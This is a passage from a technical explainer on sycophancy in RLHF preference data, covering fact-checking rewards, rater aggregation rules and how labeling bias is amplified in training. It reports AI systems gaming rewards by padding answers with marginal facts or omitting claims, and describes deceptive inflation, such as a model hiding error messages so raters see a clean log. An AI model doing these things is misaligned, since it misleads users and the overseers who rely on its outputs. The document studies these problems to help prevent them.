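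On a 96-question test for false statements about images, the model scored 1.8 both before and after ordinary RLHF, and 2.1 with the augmented version. The gain and the test are both small, and the comparison doesn't show how much the captions and the deductions each contributed. The team also acknowledged that short or evasive answers can do well on the test.

For the flu pair, the developer would place "antibiotics do not act on viruses" beside the prompt whenever the reward model scores an answer. But the reward model still learns from the raters, and if they chose A, it may learn to ignore the fact. Sun and colleagues told their raters to choose the answer with fewer false statements and to consider helpfulness only in a tie, so the labels mostly agreed with the added facts.

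### How accurate the checkers are

The simplest checker looks for an exact match. This works when the whole answer is "Canberra", but a search for that word would also accept "You're right, it's Sydney, though many people say Canberra". Sharma and colleagues used a similar rule to count how often models repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. An answer counted only if it named the wrong poet and never mentioned the right one, so the count could have missed some repeated mistakes.

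Exact matching can also be a poor training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a reward based only on exact matches performed worst of three designs, even when the final test also used exact matching. In the training of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), replacing a rule-based maths checker with AI checkers improved results on science and maths tasks by 2.0% on average.

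Code allows a more direct check. If a user insists that their function handles an empty list, the developer can run it on one. The test shows whether that claim is true, but not whether the function is secure or well designed.

Long answers are much harder to check. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared checkers on two sets of long answers in which every claim already had a label. The table shows how often each checker passed a claim labeled unsupported.

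| Checker | Searches per answer | Bad claims passed, first set | Bad claims passed, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | None | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | None | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 42% | 36% |

The team's own checker, EAVer, is a small model trained to group related claims and search only when it is unsure. Before that training, the same model accepted about 90% of bad claims. When an untrained checker has to guess, it tends to guess that a claim is true. This is worrying for preference data because raters also tend to accept confident falsehoods, so the checker may miss the same errors. Well-known facts with a prepared reference should be easier to check than the obscure details in these tests, but developers should measure this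 before relying on it.

A checker doesn't have to be the best to be useful in training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small chat models on medical, legal and financial questions, with various AI checkers grading the answers against written criteria. The checkers that agreed most with three stronger models didn't always produce the best chat models. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three stronger models. Chat models trained with Gemma scored on average within one point of the best result from any checker the team trained with. But one of the weakest checkers left the smallest chat model worse than it had been before training.

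The type of error a checker makes matters as well as the number, because training pushes the model towards whatever the checker wrongly accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a checker that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. When that checker gave the model credit for newly meeting a criterion during training, the panel disagreed in 15 to 28% of cases. Missing errors at random mostly adds noise, but if a checker misses errors when an answer sounds certain, the model learns to sound certain.

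### Rewards for factual answers

Since 2025, several teams have run checkers during training to score each new answer as the model produces it. The obvious reward is the share of claims that a source supports, but a model can raise that share without becoming more useful. In an early experiment at Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a model answer "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then reciting correct facts about immigration law. They settled on a reward with three parts:

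reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number that the checker finds support for. The first part rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance, as judged by an AI model. The team tested combinations of these on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
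|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The AI judge least preferred the version with the most accurate and detailed answers, because it padded them with true but marginal facts. Adding relevance to the reward fixed this, but it also brought back a preference judgement, which can favour agreement over truth. The team's main version set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. Under that reward, an answer with ten supported claims out of ten scores 10/11, or 0.909, and an answer with nine out of ten scores 0.818. If only the second answer is judged better than the original model's, it gains the 0.1 from μ and ends up with the higher score, 0.918, even though its false claim could be the one about antibiotics.

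*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward to reduce incorrect claims with little loss of general chat quality. An answer gets 1 if an AI checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In long answers from Qwen3-8B, this reward reduced the share of incorrect claims from 61.9% to 37.5%, while the model's score on a test of general chat quality fell from 54.7 to 53.9. A graded reward based on VeriScore reduced the share of incorrect claims to 40.6%, but lowered the chat score to 42.2.

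The model became more accurate mostly by leaving things out. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model started declining questions it couldn't answer.

Admitting ignorance is better than inventing an answer, but the reward gives it the same score as a correct answer. A model could tell the flu patient that it isn't sure whether antibiotics help and still score 1. That answer would fail under the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations because it doesn't refute the false premise.

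### A thousand pairs, worked through

Suppose a developer has 1,000 mixed pairs, and raters wrongly chose the agreeing answer in 250 of them. The developer has references for 60% of the pairs, and the errors are spread evenly. The checker catches 90% of the errors it can check, but also flags 5% of the correct labels. The developer flips every flagged label.

| | Checkable | Not checkable | Total |
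|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels before checking | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Wrong labels caught and flipped | 135 | 0 | 135 |
| Wrong labels missed | 15 | 100 | 115 |
| Correct labels flipped by mistake | About 22 | 0 | About 22 |
| Wrong labels after checking | About 37 | 100 | About 137 |

Checking reduces the share of wrong labels from 25% to about 14%. Most of the remaining errors are in pairs the developer couldn't check, so adding references would help more than improving the checker. Catching every checkable error would leave 122 wrong labels, while extending the references to 80% of pairs would leave 100. More wrong labels probably remain than the table shows, since raters are likely to make more mistakes on obscure subjects, where references are also harder to find.

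A catch rate of 90% is also optimistic. The best checkers in the EAVer comparison caught a little over 60% of bad claims. At 60%, the developer would end up with about 182 wrong labels.

Dropping the flagged pairs would leave about 843, of which 115, again about 14%, would have wrong labels. But the developer would lose 135 examples of a correction beating a falsehood, and the uncheckable pairs would grow from 40% to 47% of the data. A third option is to send the roughly 157 flagged pairs to specialists. At the $10 per pair assumed earlier, that would cost about $1,570, compared with $10,000 for having them judge every pair.

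Flipping can also make the labels worse. If raters had made very few mistakes, the checker would flag more correct labels than wrong ones. With these rates, that happens when fewer than about 5% of the checkable labels were wrong to begin with.

### What an ideal judge would leave

The test by Sharma and colleagues described earlier drew 4,096 answers from a model told to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, while an ideal judge would have done so about 25% of the time. Asking the reward model to consider only factual accuracy also helped, but far less.

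Even an ideal judge will sometimes pick an answer that wrongly agrees with the user, because it can only choose from the answers it gets. If the model corrects the user once in 1,000 attempts, 4,096 attempts will include a correction about 98% of the time. If it does so once in 20,000 attempts, that falls to about 19%. Training has the same limit, since a reward can't reinforce a correction that the model never produces. A developer can get around this by adding a correction written by a person or by a model with different instructions. An ordinary chat model that hasn't been told to deceive would also give the judge more truthful answers to choose from.

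Some of the 25% may not be failures. Claude 2 decided which answers were truthful and counted only those that "clearly and undeniably" refuted the claim, so an answer that sensibly qualified the claim would have counted as sycophantic. The list of misconceptions isn't perfect either. One of the hardest is the claim that an average woman who struggled with her weight founded Weight Watchers, which is a fair description of Jean Nidetch, the housewife who started it. On that item, the "ideal" judge would prefer an answer that wrongly corrects the user.

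### Where checking fails

A wrong reference can do more damage than a wrong vote because it decides every pair on the subject. If 50 prompts mention Weight Watchers, the developer gets 50 wrong labels, all in the same direction. References also go out of date. Sharma and colleagues asked models which country produced the most rice in 2020, a question with a fixed answer. Without the year, somebody would have to recheck the answer after each harvest. It makes sense to give each reference a review date and to recheck any that reliable raters keep contradicting.

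Retrieved sources can be incomplete. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. Their checker looks only for contradictions, so it passes any false claim that the pages don't mention. Rewarding only claims that a source supports penalises true claims whose sources are hard to find. When labelling pairs, a developer can avoid both problems by recording no verdict if the sources neither support nor contradict a claim, and keeping the rater's choice.

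Omissions are harder to deal with. A checker that looks for false claims will pass the earlier answer that only explains how to take the antibiotics. Training can encourage such answers, because making fewer claims is the safest way to avoid a false one. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to avoid errors by giving less information. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B only for answers with no unsupported sentences. The share of answers that met this standard rose from 21% to 41%, but the answers' average score for covering the important points fell from 0.46 to 0.33.

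Wang, Yang and colleagues' remedy was a checklist for each question of the points a good answer should include. For the flu prompt, the list would include "says that antibiotics don't work on flu". In their best-balanced version, half the reward depends on having no unsupported sentence, 40% on the checklist, and 10% on beating the original model's answer. This raised both measures, though only 27% of answers were fully supported. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses checklists, prepared in advance so that training needs no live searches.

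That balance can still favour silence. Suppose the flu checklist has one required point and no optional ones, in which case their formula gives 0.8 for full coverage. Leaving aside the last 10%, the answers score as follows:

| Answer | No unsupported sentence (50%) | Checklist (40%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user, fully supported | 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Explains only how to take antibiotics | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
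| Corrects the user, with one unsupported detail | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Of the bottom two answers, only the last tells the patient what they need to know, but it scores lower. For prompts with a false premise, a developer could reward only answers that correct the premise.

True statements can also mislead. Doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics to people with flu, as in the debate example, but a patient could easily conclude from this that antibiotics treat flu. Splitting an answer into claims makes this harder to spot, since the checker looks at each claim separately. Checking the model's reasoning, as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) does sentence by sentence, would catch a false step but not a misleading selection of true ones. It might be better for the checker to ask what the user would believe about antibiotics after reading the whole answer.

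Flattery can pass the check for a similar reason. Suppose a user plans to quit their job and sell homemade soup to people with flu. One answer calls the plan brilliant and adds correct facts about food licences and when flu season starts. Another gives fewer facts but points out that the user would have almost no income in summer. The checker ignores "brilliant" because it is an opinion, and marks the rest of the first answer as accurate. If the developer rewards the number of supported claims, the check favours the flattering answer and makes the problem worse. For a pair like this, the check should only penalise factual errors, and raters should judge everything else.

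## Combining several people's ratings

If a pair has no reference answer, its label depends on the raters' votes. A developer who collects several votes per pair needs a rule for combining them into one label, which is called aggregation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that published projects do this in very different ways and often explain their choice only partly or not at all. The choice matters because a rule that averages out careless mistakes can also strengthen a mistake that most raters share.

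### When a majority helps and when it hurts

Suppose five raters judge a pair independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the true answer. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five raters is right 68% of the time and the majority of 25 about 85%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority of five is right 32% of the time and the majority of 25 only 15%. A popular misconception can easily push raters' accuracy below 50%, and each extra pair of raters then makes the majority label less likely to be right. Sharma and colleagues, who also used the majority vote of five raters, suggest combining more people's preferences to improve reward models. By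 this arithmetic, that works only for misconceptions that fewer than half of the raters would endorse.

Majority voting can raise overall accuracy while lowering it on some pairs. Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time on 80 ordinary pairs and 35% of the time on 20 pairs about popular misconceptions. A single rater gets about 67 of the 100 pairs right, and a majority of five gets about 76. But on the 20 misconception pairs, accuracy falls from 35% to 24%.

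Majority voting also enlarges the preference that the reward model learns. In the flu example, 60% of raters chose answer A, which gave it a reward lead of 0.41. If a developer has many such pairs and labels each by a majority of five raters, A wins 68% of the labels and its lead grows to 0.77. With β at 1, training would raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 48% rather than to 39%. The mixed-pair bias statistic keeps its sign but nearly doubles.

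Majority vote is hard to beat when raters make ordinary mistakes. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, 2019) found that more elaborate methods do better mainly when each item has three labels or fewer, or when many workers are unreliable. With five or more labels from mostly good workers, most of these methods did worse than majority vote. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 sets of human labels for tasks such as classifying images and detecting toxic comments. The majority was usually right more often than its share of the votes suggested, so a three-to-two majority was usually more than 60% likely to be right. But these were not preference data, and an average over many items can't show how well majority vote does on popular misconceptions.

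### Why five raters may count as two

The jury arithmetic assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. But raters who have read the same websites, or who find the same wording persuasive, tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. A developer can measure this correlated error with gold questions. Suppose two raters each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 4. If they both miss 9, the correlation between their errors is (0.09 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.3.

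With n raters and an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent raters is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five raters with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent raters (5 / 2.2), and twenty-five count as about 3. Adding more raters cannot raise the count above about 3.3 (1 / 0.3). These figures are approximate because the formula is exact for average errors only if every rater's errors vary by the same amount, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

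Raters can have a low average correlation and still make the same mistakes on some pairs. In the example with 80 ordinary pairs and 20 misconceptions, the correlation over all 100 pairs is only about 0.12, so five raters count as 3.4 independent ones. Yet the majority is wrong on three quarters of the misconception pairs, so developers should check accuracy on mixed pairs separately.

Most measurements of correlated error come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On the main dataset, their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas the majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of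 the time. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges, and their majority vote scored 92.7%, below the best single judge's 95.5%.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they did better than any single configuration.

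Kohli estimates that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the sentence tasks, so people seem to be considerably more independent than the AI judges. But the "right" answer in those tasks was the one most of 100 people had chosen. A misconception shared by most people would have counted as correct, so the estimate leaves out the kind of error that matters most on false-premise prompts.

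For the same reason, high agreement doesn't show that raters are right. Two raters agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) whether each has a 90% chance of choosing the correction or a 90% chance of choosing the false answer. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI, accounts for this by treating both a correct label and a shared bias as possible explanations whenever raters agree.

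### Working conditions as a possible shared cause

Besides sharing beliefs, raters often work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that prolonged strain leads raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

In one illustrative case, raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain raises their preference for agreeable answers by 15 percentage points. This raises the overall win rate of those answers by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, which gives them a lead of 0.12 in log-odds. The shift is the same whether or not the raters' errors are correlated, but correlation makes it harder to measure. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

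This remains a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference ratings or directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. A developer with rater IDs and timestamps could test the hypothesis by checking whether raters choose validating answers more often late in a session or after a run of distressing prompts. If they don't, after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis becomes less plausible.

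### Weighting raters by gold questions

The main alternatives to a simple majority depend on different assumptions:

| Rule | What has to be true | Tests on preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Most raters are right about the pair | With AI judges, against known answers |
| Gold-question weights | Accuracy on gold questions carries over to other pairs | A small trial with human raters, and one with AI judges |
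| Dawid-Skene | Raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed | With human raters, but scored on general quality |
| Surprisingly popular | People who know the truth also know that others don't | A related method, with AI raters only |
| Keeping the split | The share of votes is worth learning | With human ratings, but not scored on truth |

A developer who knows how often each rater is right can give more accurate raters more weight. If raters err independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This weight is zero for a rater who is right half the time, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, and 2.20 for one who is right 90% of the time, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters.

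These weights depend heavily on which gold questions the developer uses. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of ordinary gold questions but only 30% of gold mixed pairs in which the agreeing answer is wrong. If the test has 90 ordinary questions and 10 mixed pairs, the rater scores 84% overall and gets a weight of 1.66. Three such raters choose answer A for the flu pair. Two others, who are right 80% of the time on both kinds of question, choose B. With the overall weights, A wins 4.97 to 2.77. With weights based only on mixed pairs, each of the three raters has a weight of −0.85, so B wins.

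With a negative weight, a vote for A counts as evidence for B, which is risky unless the gold pairs closely match the pair in question. Setting negative weights to zero is safer, and B still wins. The gold set also needs pairs in which the user is right, because otherwise a rater who always prefers disagreement would get a high weight.

Weighting raters reliably requires many gold questions. A score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points on 20 questions and about 8 points on 100. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to check to tell a careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. On three preference datasets, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels, even under ideal conditions, because most pairs were close calls. The number was far lower on a fourth dataset, where the better answer was usually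 clear. Mixed pairs with an obvious factual error, used as gold questions, should be more like the fourth dataset. However, the calculation assumes that bad raters choose at random, so it doesn't cover a rater who consistently favours agreement.

In a small trial on preference data reported in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 raters each judged nine pairs, including two gold questions, and were paid a bonus if they got both gold questions right. Those who did were more accurate on the other seven pairs. Two gold questions are enough for a bonus scheme but not for setting weights, because someone who guesses will get both right a quarter of the time.

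Some developers remove unreliable raters altogether. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show whether the old or new verdicts were right. Removing inconsistent raters also leaves in those who are consistently wrong, such as someone who always rates answers on the belief that antibiotics cure flu.

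Weighting raters by accuracy can't help much if the most accurate raters make the same mistakes as everyone else. Kohli weighted the nine AI judges by their accuracy on items with known answers, which raised the panel's score on the main dataset from 72.0% to 72.2% and left its RewardBench score unchanged.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each rater's error rates from the votes alone:

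1. Label every pair by majority vote.
2. For each rater, work out how often they choose each answer when the current label favours it and when it doesn't.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each label is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

This can identify raters who habitually favour agreement. Suppose two lenient raters choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when the correction is better. A careful rater is right 80% of the time in both cases. On one pair, the lenient raters choose the agreeing answer and the careful rater chooses the correction. If both answers started with an even chance, the odds in favour of the agreeing answer are

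(0.9 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.56

That is a probability of 36%, so the correction wins with only one vote out of three. This works only if the developer records votes as "agreeing" and "correcting". If the records only say "first answer" and "second answer", in random order, a preference for agreement looks like ordinary carelessness.

The method fails when most raters share the same misconceptions. Suppose three of five raters believe a set of health myths. On 80 ordinary pairs, each rater matches the majority label 72 times. On 20 pairs about the myths, the three believers outvote the other two every time. Each believer therefore matches the majority on 92 of the 100 pairs and each informed rater on only 72, so the method assigns the believers higher reliability. When it recalculates the labels for the myth pairs, it gives the false answers a probability of over 99%, although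 they won by only three votes to two.

Singer and colleagues found a milder form of this overconfidence in their 39 datasets. According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), Dawid-Skene is better than majority vote at finding a few experts among many people who answer at random. It can do worse when raters specialise, because it may trust an expert on one kind of item with every other kind. For example, it may trust a rater who is excellent on grammar but hopeless on medicine to judge both.

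*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes several related methods, including GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is, and MACE, which assumes that raters either know the answer or give a meaningless one. These methods also infer reliability from patterns in the votes, so they can't detect a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on human preference data. They applied a Dawid-Skene-style method to the helpfulness ratings in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and in part of HelpSteer2. They dropped pairs the method classified as ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed.

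The method raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so it removed many pairs that simple averaging would have given a winner. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the remaining pairs won 46.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, up from 43.7% with ordinary training. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Results for the other model and training methods mostly improved too, but the Arena-Hard score fell slightly in two cases.

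Dropping the pairs that raters had said they were least confident about gave a smaller gain (45.2% on Arena-Hard), so the reliability estimates seem to do more than remove difficult pairs.

However, both tests measure which answers a judge prefers, not which are true. A model could score better on both and still agree with every false premise. Giving pairs extra weight when raters agree is also a problem for mixed pairs, because a pair gets the highest weight when every rater shares the same misconception.

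Kohli tested Dawid-Skene with AI judges against known answers. It lowered the panel's score on the main dataset from 72.0% to 70.7% and left its RewardBench score unchanged at 92.7%. Across four datasets, neither Dawid-Skene nor accuracy weights closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's score and what independent judges would have achieved. A method that accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on another dataset.

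### The surprisingly popular answer

A minority that knows the truth can sometimes win if raters also predict how others will vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew the capital is Harrisburg said no, but expected to be in the minority. The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which in this case was "no".

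For the flu example, the developer would ask raters whether antibiotics cure flu and what share of other raters will say yes. Suppose 60% say yes and predict on average that 85% of the others will say yes. The other 40% say no and predict on average that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%. Only 60% said yes, which is less than predicted, so the developer would take "no" as the answer.

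Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Most predictions for the general knowledge questions were close to an even split, so they had little effect. Weighting votes by confidence did not solve the Philadelphia problem, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

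*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) extended the test to rankings, using 12,384 responses about countries' populations, films' box-office earnings and painting prices. When people ranked four items and predicted how others would rank them, the usual Copeland voting rule, which counts head-to-head wins, produced an overall ranking that correlated at 0.13 with the true one. Adding the predictions raised the correlation to 0.54.

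None of this evidence comes from preference data for chat models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested a related approach on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but used AI models as the raters.

It is safer to apply the rule to a question about the claim itself than to "Which answer is better?" People who like plain answers may know that most others prefer warm ones, so a plain answer could be surprisingly popular without being more accurate.

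Even then, the method can pick a fringe belief. Suppose 10% of raters believe a false claim and predict that 15% of people share it, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 6%, so the false claim is more popular than expected. The guarantee that Prelec and colleagues proved assumes that people know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false, but here most people underestimate how many others believe the claim.

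The rule also needs a large panel. Suppose 90% of raters accept a true claim and everyone predicts that 85% will. In a panel of five, if even one rater dissents, the actual share falls to 80% or lower and the false answer wins. This happens 41% of the time, compared with about 4% for a panel of 100. A developer could afford a large panel for a common misconception, since one verdict on whether antibiotics treat flu could be reused for every pair of responses on that question.

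### Keeping the split

A developer can also keep all the votes and train on the split. Three votes for A and two for B then give A's score a lead of 0.41. A single label for A omits the two votes for B, so training pushes the scores further apart. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a dataset of summaries in which raters split 11 to 11 on one pair and 22 to 0 on another. Labeling each pair with a single winner would make the tied pair look the same as the unanimous one.

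Recording how raters split, rather than only the majority's choice, avoids amplifying the majority's preference, but the answer most raters prefer still leads. The reward model also may not learn the split. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every rater's vote. Developers should check for this on pairs not used in training.

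The split in votes is also useful for deciding which pairs to send to specialists. This works for misconceptions that divide raters, but if 95% of raters share a misconception, all five votes will favour it 77% of the time.

### When raters also say how much better an answer is

Some projects ask raters whether the preferred answer is slightly better, better or much better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives strong preferences more influence in training, on the grounds that raters make more mistakes when the difference is slight. That is reasonable for ordinary pairs, but with mixed pairs, a rater who likes a confident, flattering answer may call it much better, while one who prefers a fussy correction may call it only slightly better.

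The effect depends on the formula. HelpSteer2-Preference multiplies the training loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, by 3, 2 or 1 depending on the strength of the preference. Meta's Llama 2 instead required the preferred answer to outscore the other by a margin, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses multipliers of 10, 3 and 1. The table shows A's best-fitting lead for two sets of votes, and a minus sign means B leads.

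| Votes | No strengths | Multiply by 3, 2, 1 | Margin of 3, 2, 1 | Multiply by 10, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two say A is much better, three say B is slightly better | −0.41 | +0.69 | −0.40 | +1.90 |
| Four say A is much better, one says B is slightly better | +1.39 | +2.48 | +4.11 | +3.69 |

With multipliers, two enthusiastic raters can outvote three others. The margin hardly changes that result, but it nearly triples A's lead when most raters prefer A.

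*Beyond Binary Preferences* criticises these numbers as arbitrary because they don't come from any model of how people choose between "slightly" and "much". It proposes learning from the data how large a score difference each phrase represents. This would make the scale more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether a rater strongly preferred a response because it was better or because it was flattering. Raters also use such scales differently, as the two contractors' raters did in HelpSteer3. A developer can at least rescale each rater's strength ratings to the same average, so that someone who always says "much better" doesn't get three times the influence.

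Three simple methods limit the effect of strong preferences. The first caps the strengths, the second ignores them and counts only which answer each rater ranked higher, and the third scores truth separately and uses strengths only if the answers are equally accurate. The next table compares the methods on three versions of the flu pair, with strengths of 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better".

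| Rule | Two who like A's tone call it much better; three who know the facts call B slightly better | All five know A is false, but three call it much better for its tone; two call B slightly better | Three who believe A call it slightly better; two who know the facts call B much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strengths | A, 6 to 3 | A, 9 to 2 | B, 6 to 3 |
| Strengths capped at 2 | A, 4 to 3 | A, 6 to 2 | B, 4 to 3 |
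| Ranking only | B, 3 to 2 | A, 3 to 2 | A, 3 to 2 |
| Majority on truth first | B | B | A |

The cap narrows the results but doesn't change any of the winners. Using only rankings stops two enthusiasts from outvoting three others, but it also discards the strong preferences of informed raters in the last case. Scoring truth first is the only rule that picks B when most raters know the facts but like A's tone, which is the situation the rating form was designed for. It fails when most raters believe the false claim. Weighting the truth scores by each rater's accuracy on gold mixed pairs might correct that, provided the gold pairs include misconceptions of the same kind. There seems to be no published comparison of these options on pairs with known facts, so a developer should test them on gold mixed pairs before choosing one.

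## Why some bias remains

None of these measures removes every label that favours agreement over truth. The claim that human preference will always keep some bias of this kind, whatever a developer does, could mean several things, and some are much easier to defend than others.

Raters don't always favour agreement where agreement is doubtful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters favoured agreement overall in all three datasets they audited, but Community Alignment raters leaned the other way on several kinds of claim. Their gap was −7.7 points on unsupported claims that users made about themselves. On contested claims about the nature of AI it was −3.2, compared with +11.1 in HH-RLHF and +12.1 in Arena.

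The claim that some bias remains could mean that no way of collecting ratings can guarantee a bias of exactly zero. This reading is easier to defend, partly because very small biases are hard to detect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 51% of mixed pairs. To have an 80% chance of telling this from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 19,600 independent judgements, and more if the raters' errors are correlated.

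Training could amplify any remaining bias toward agreement, but only if the chat model sometimes produces agreeing answers and the reward model scores them higher. Where both are true, even a small bias has some effect. For example, if agreeing answers win 51% of comparisons, their reward score is 0.04 higher, and with β at 5 this raises their share of answers from 30% to 34%.

The arguments below mostly concern the claim about guarantees. Limits on what raters can see, and on what can be inferred from their choices, explain why errors remain but not why they would favour agreement over disagreement. Whether errors lean that way depends on whether people like being affirmed.

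### Raters reward what they can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when raters can't see everything that matters. Applied to chat answers, the argument goes like this:

1. Raters judge an answer by what they can see and what they believe about the rest.
2. Some false answers therefore look better to them than the true one.
3. The reward model learns from their choices, so it scores those false answers higher.
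4. Training makes the chat model produce more answers that score highly.

In the team's model, raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but they compare the value they expect each answer to have, not its real value. Suppose a true answer is worth 1 and a false one −1, and a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that antibiotics cure flu. Answer A, which says they do, then has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and answer B, which says they don't, has −0.4. The rater chooses A 69% of the time, while a rater who knew the facts would choose it 12% of the time.

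Lang and colleagues proved that, when the highest-rated behaviour is not the best behaviour, a model trained on the ratings must go wrong in at least one of two ways. One is deceptive inflation, in which the model looks better by making raters overestimate it more. In their example, a model installs software and hides the error messages, so a rater who sees a clean log assumes nothing failed. The other is overjustification, in which the model does worse work to avoid being underrated. For example, a chat model might bury a short, correct answer under citations because raters distrust short answers.

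A developer could try to account for what raters believe. When the team tested this with simulated raters in four small cases, ordinary training failed in all of them. Training that accounted for the raters' beliefs found the best behaviour in three, though the team attributed one of those successes to luck. Even perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs may not be enough, because if two outcomes look identical to a rater, the rater's choices can't reveal which one they would prefer.

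The second step of the argument is weak because a developer can change what raters see. Anyone can look up whether antibiotics act on viruses, and a reference answer gives raters that fact directly. The argument therefore applies mainly to claims that cost more to check than the developer is willing to pay. A persuasive "correction" of a true claim would also win in the same way.

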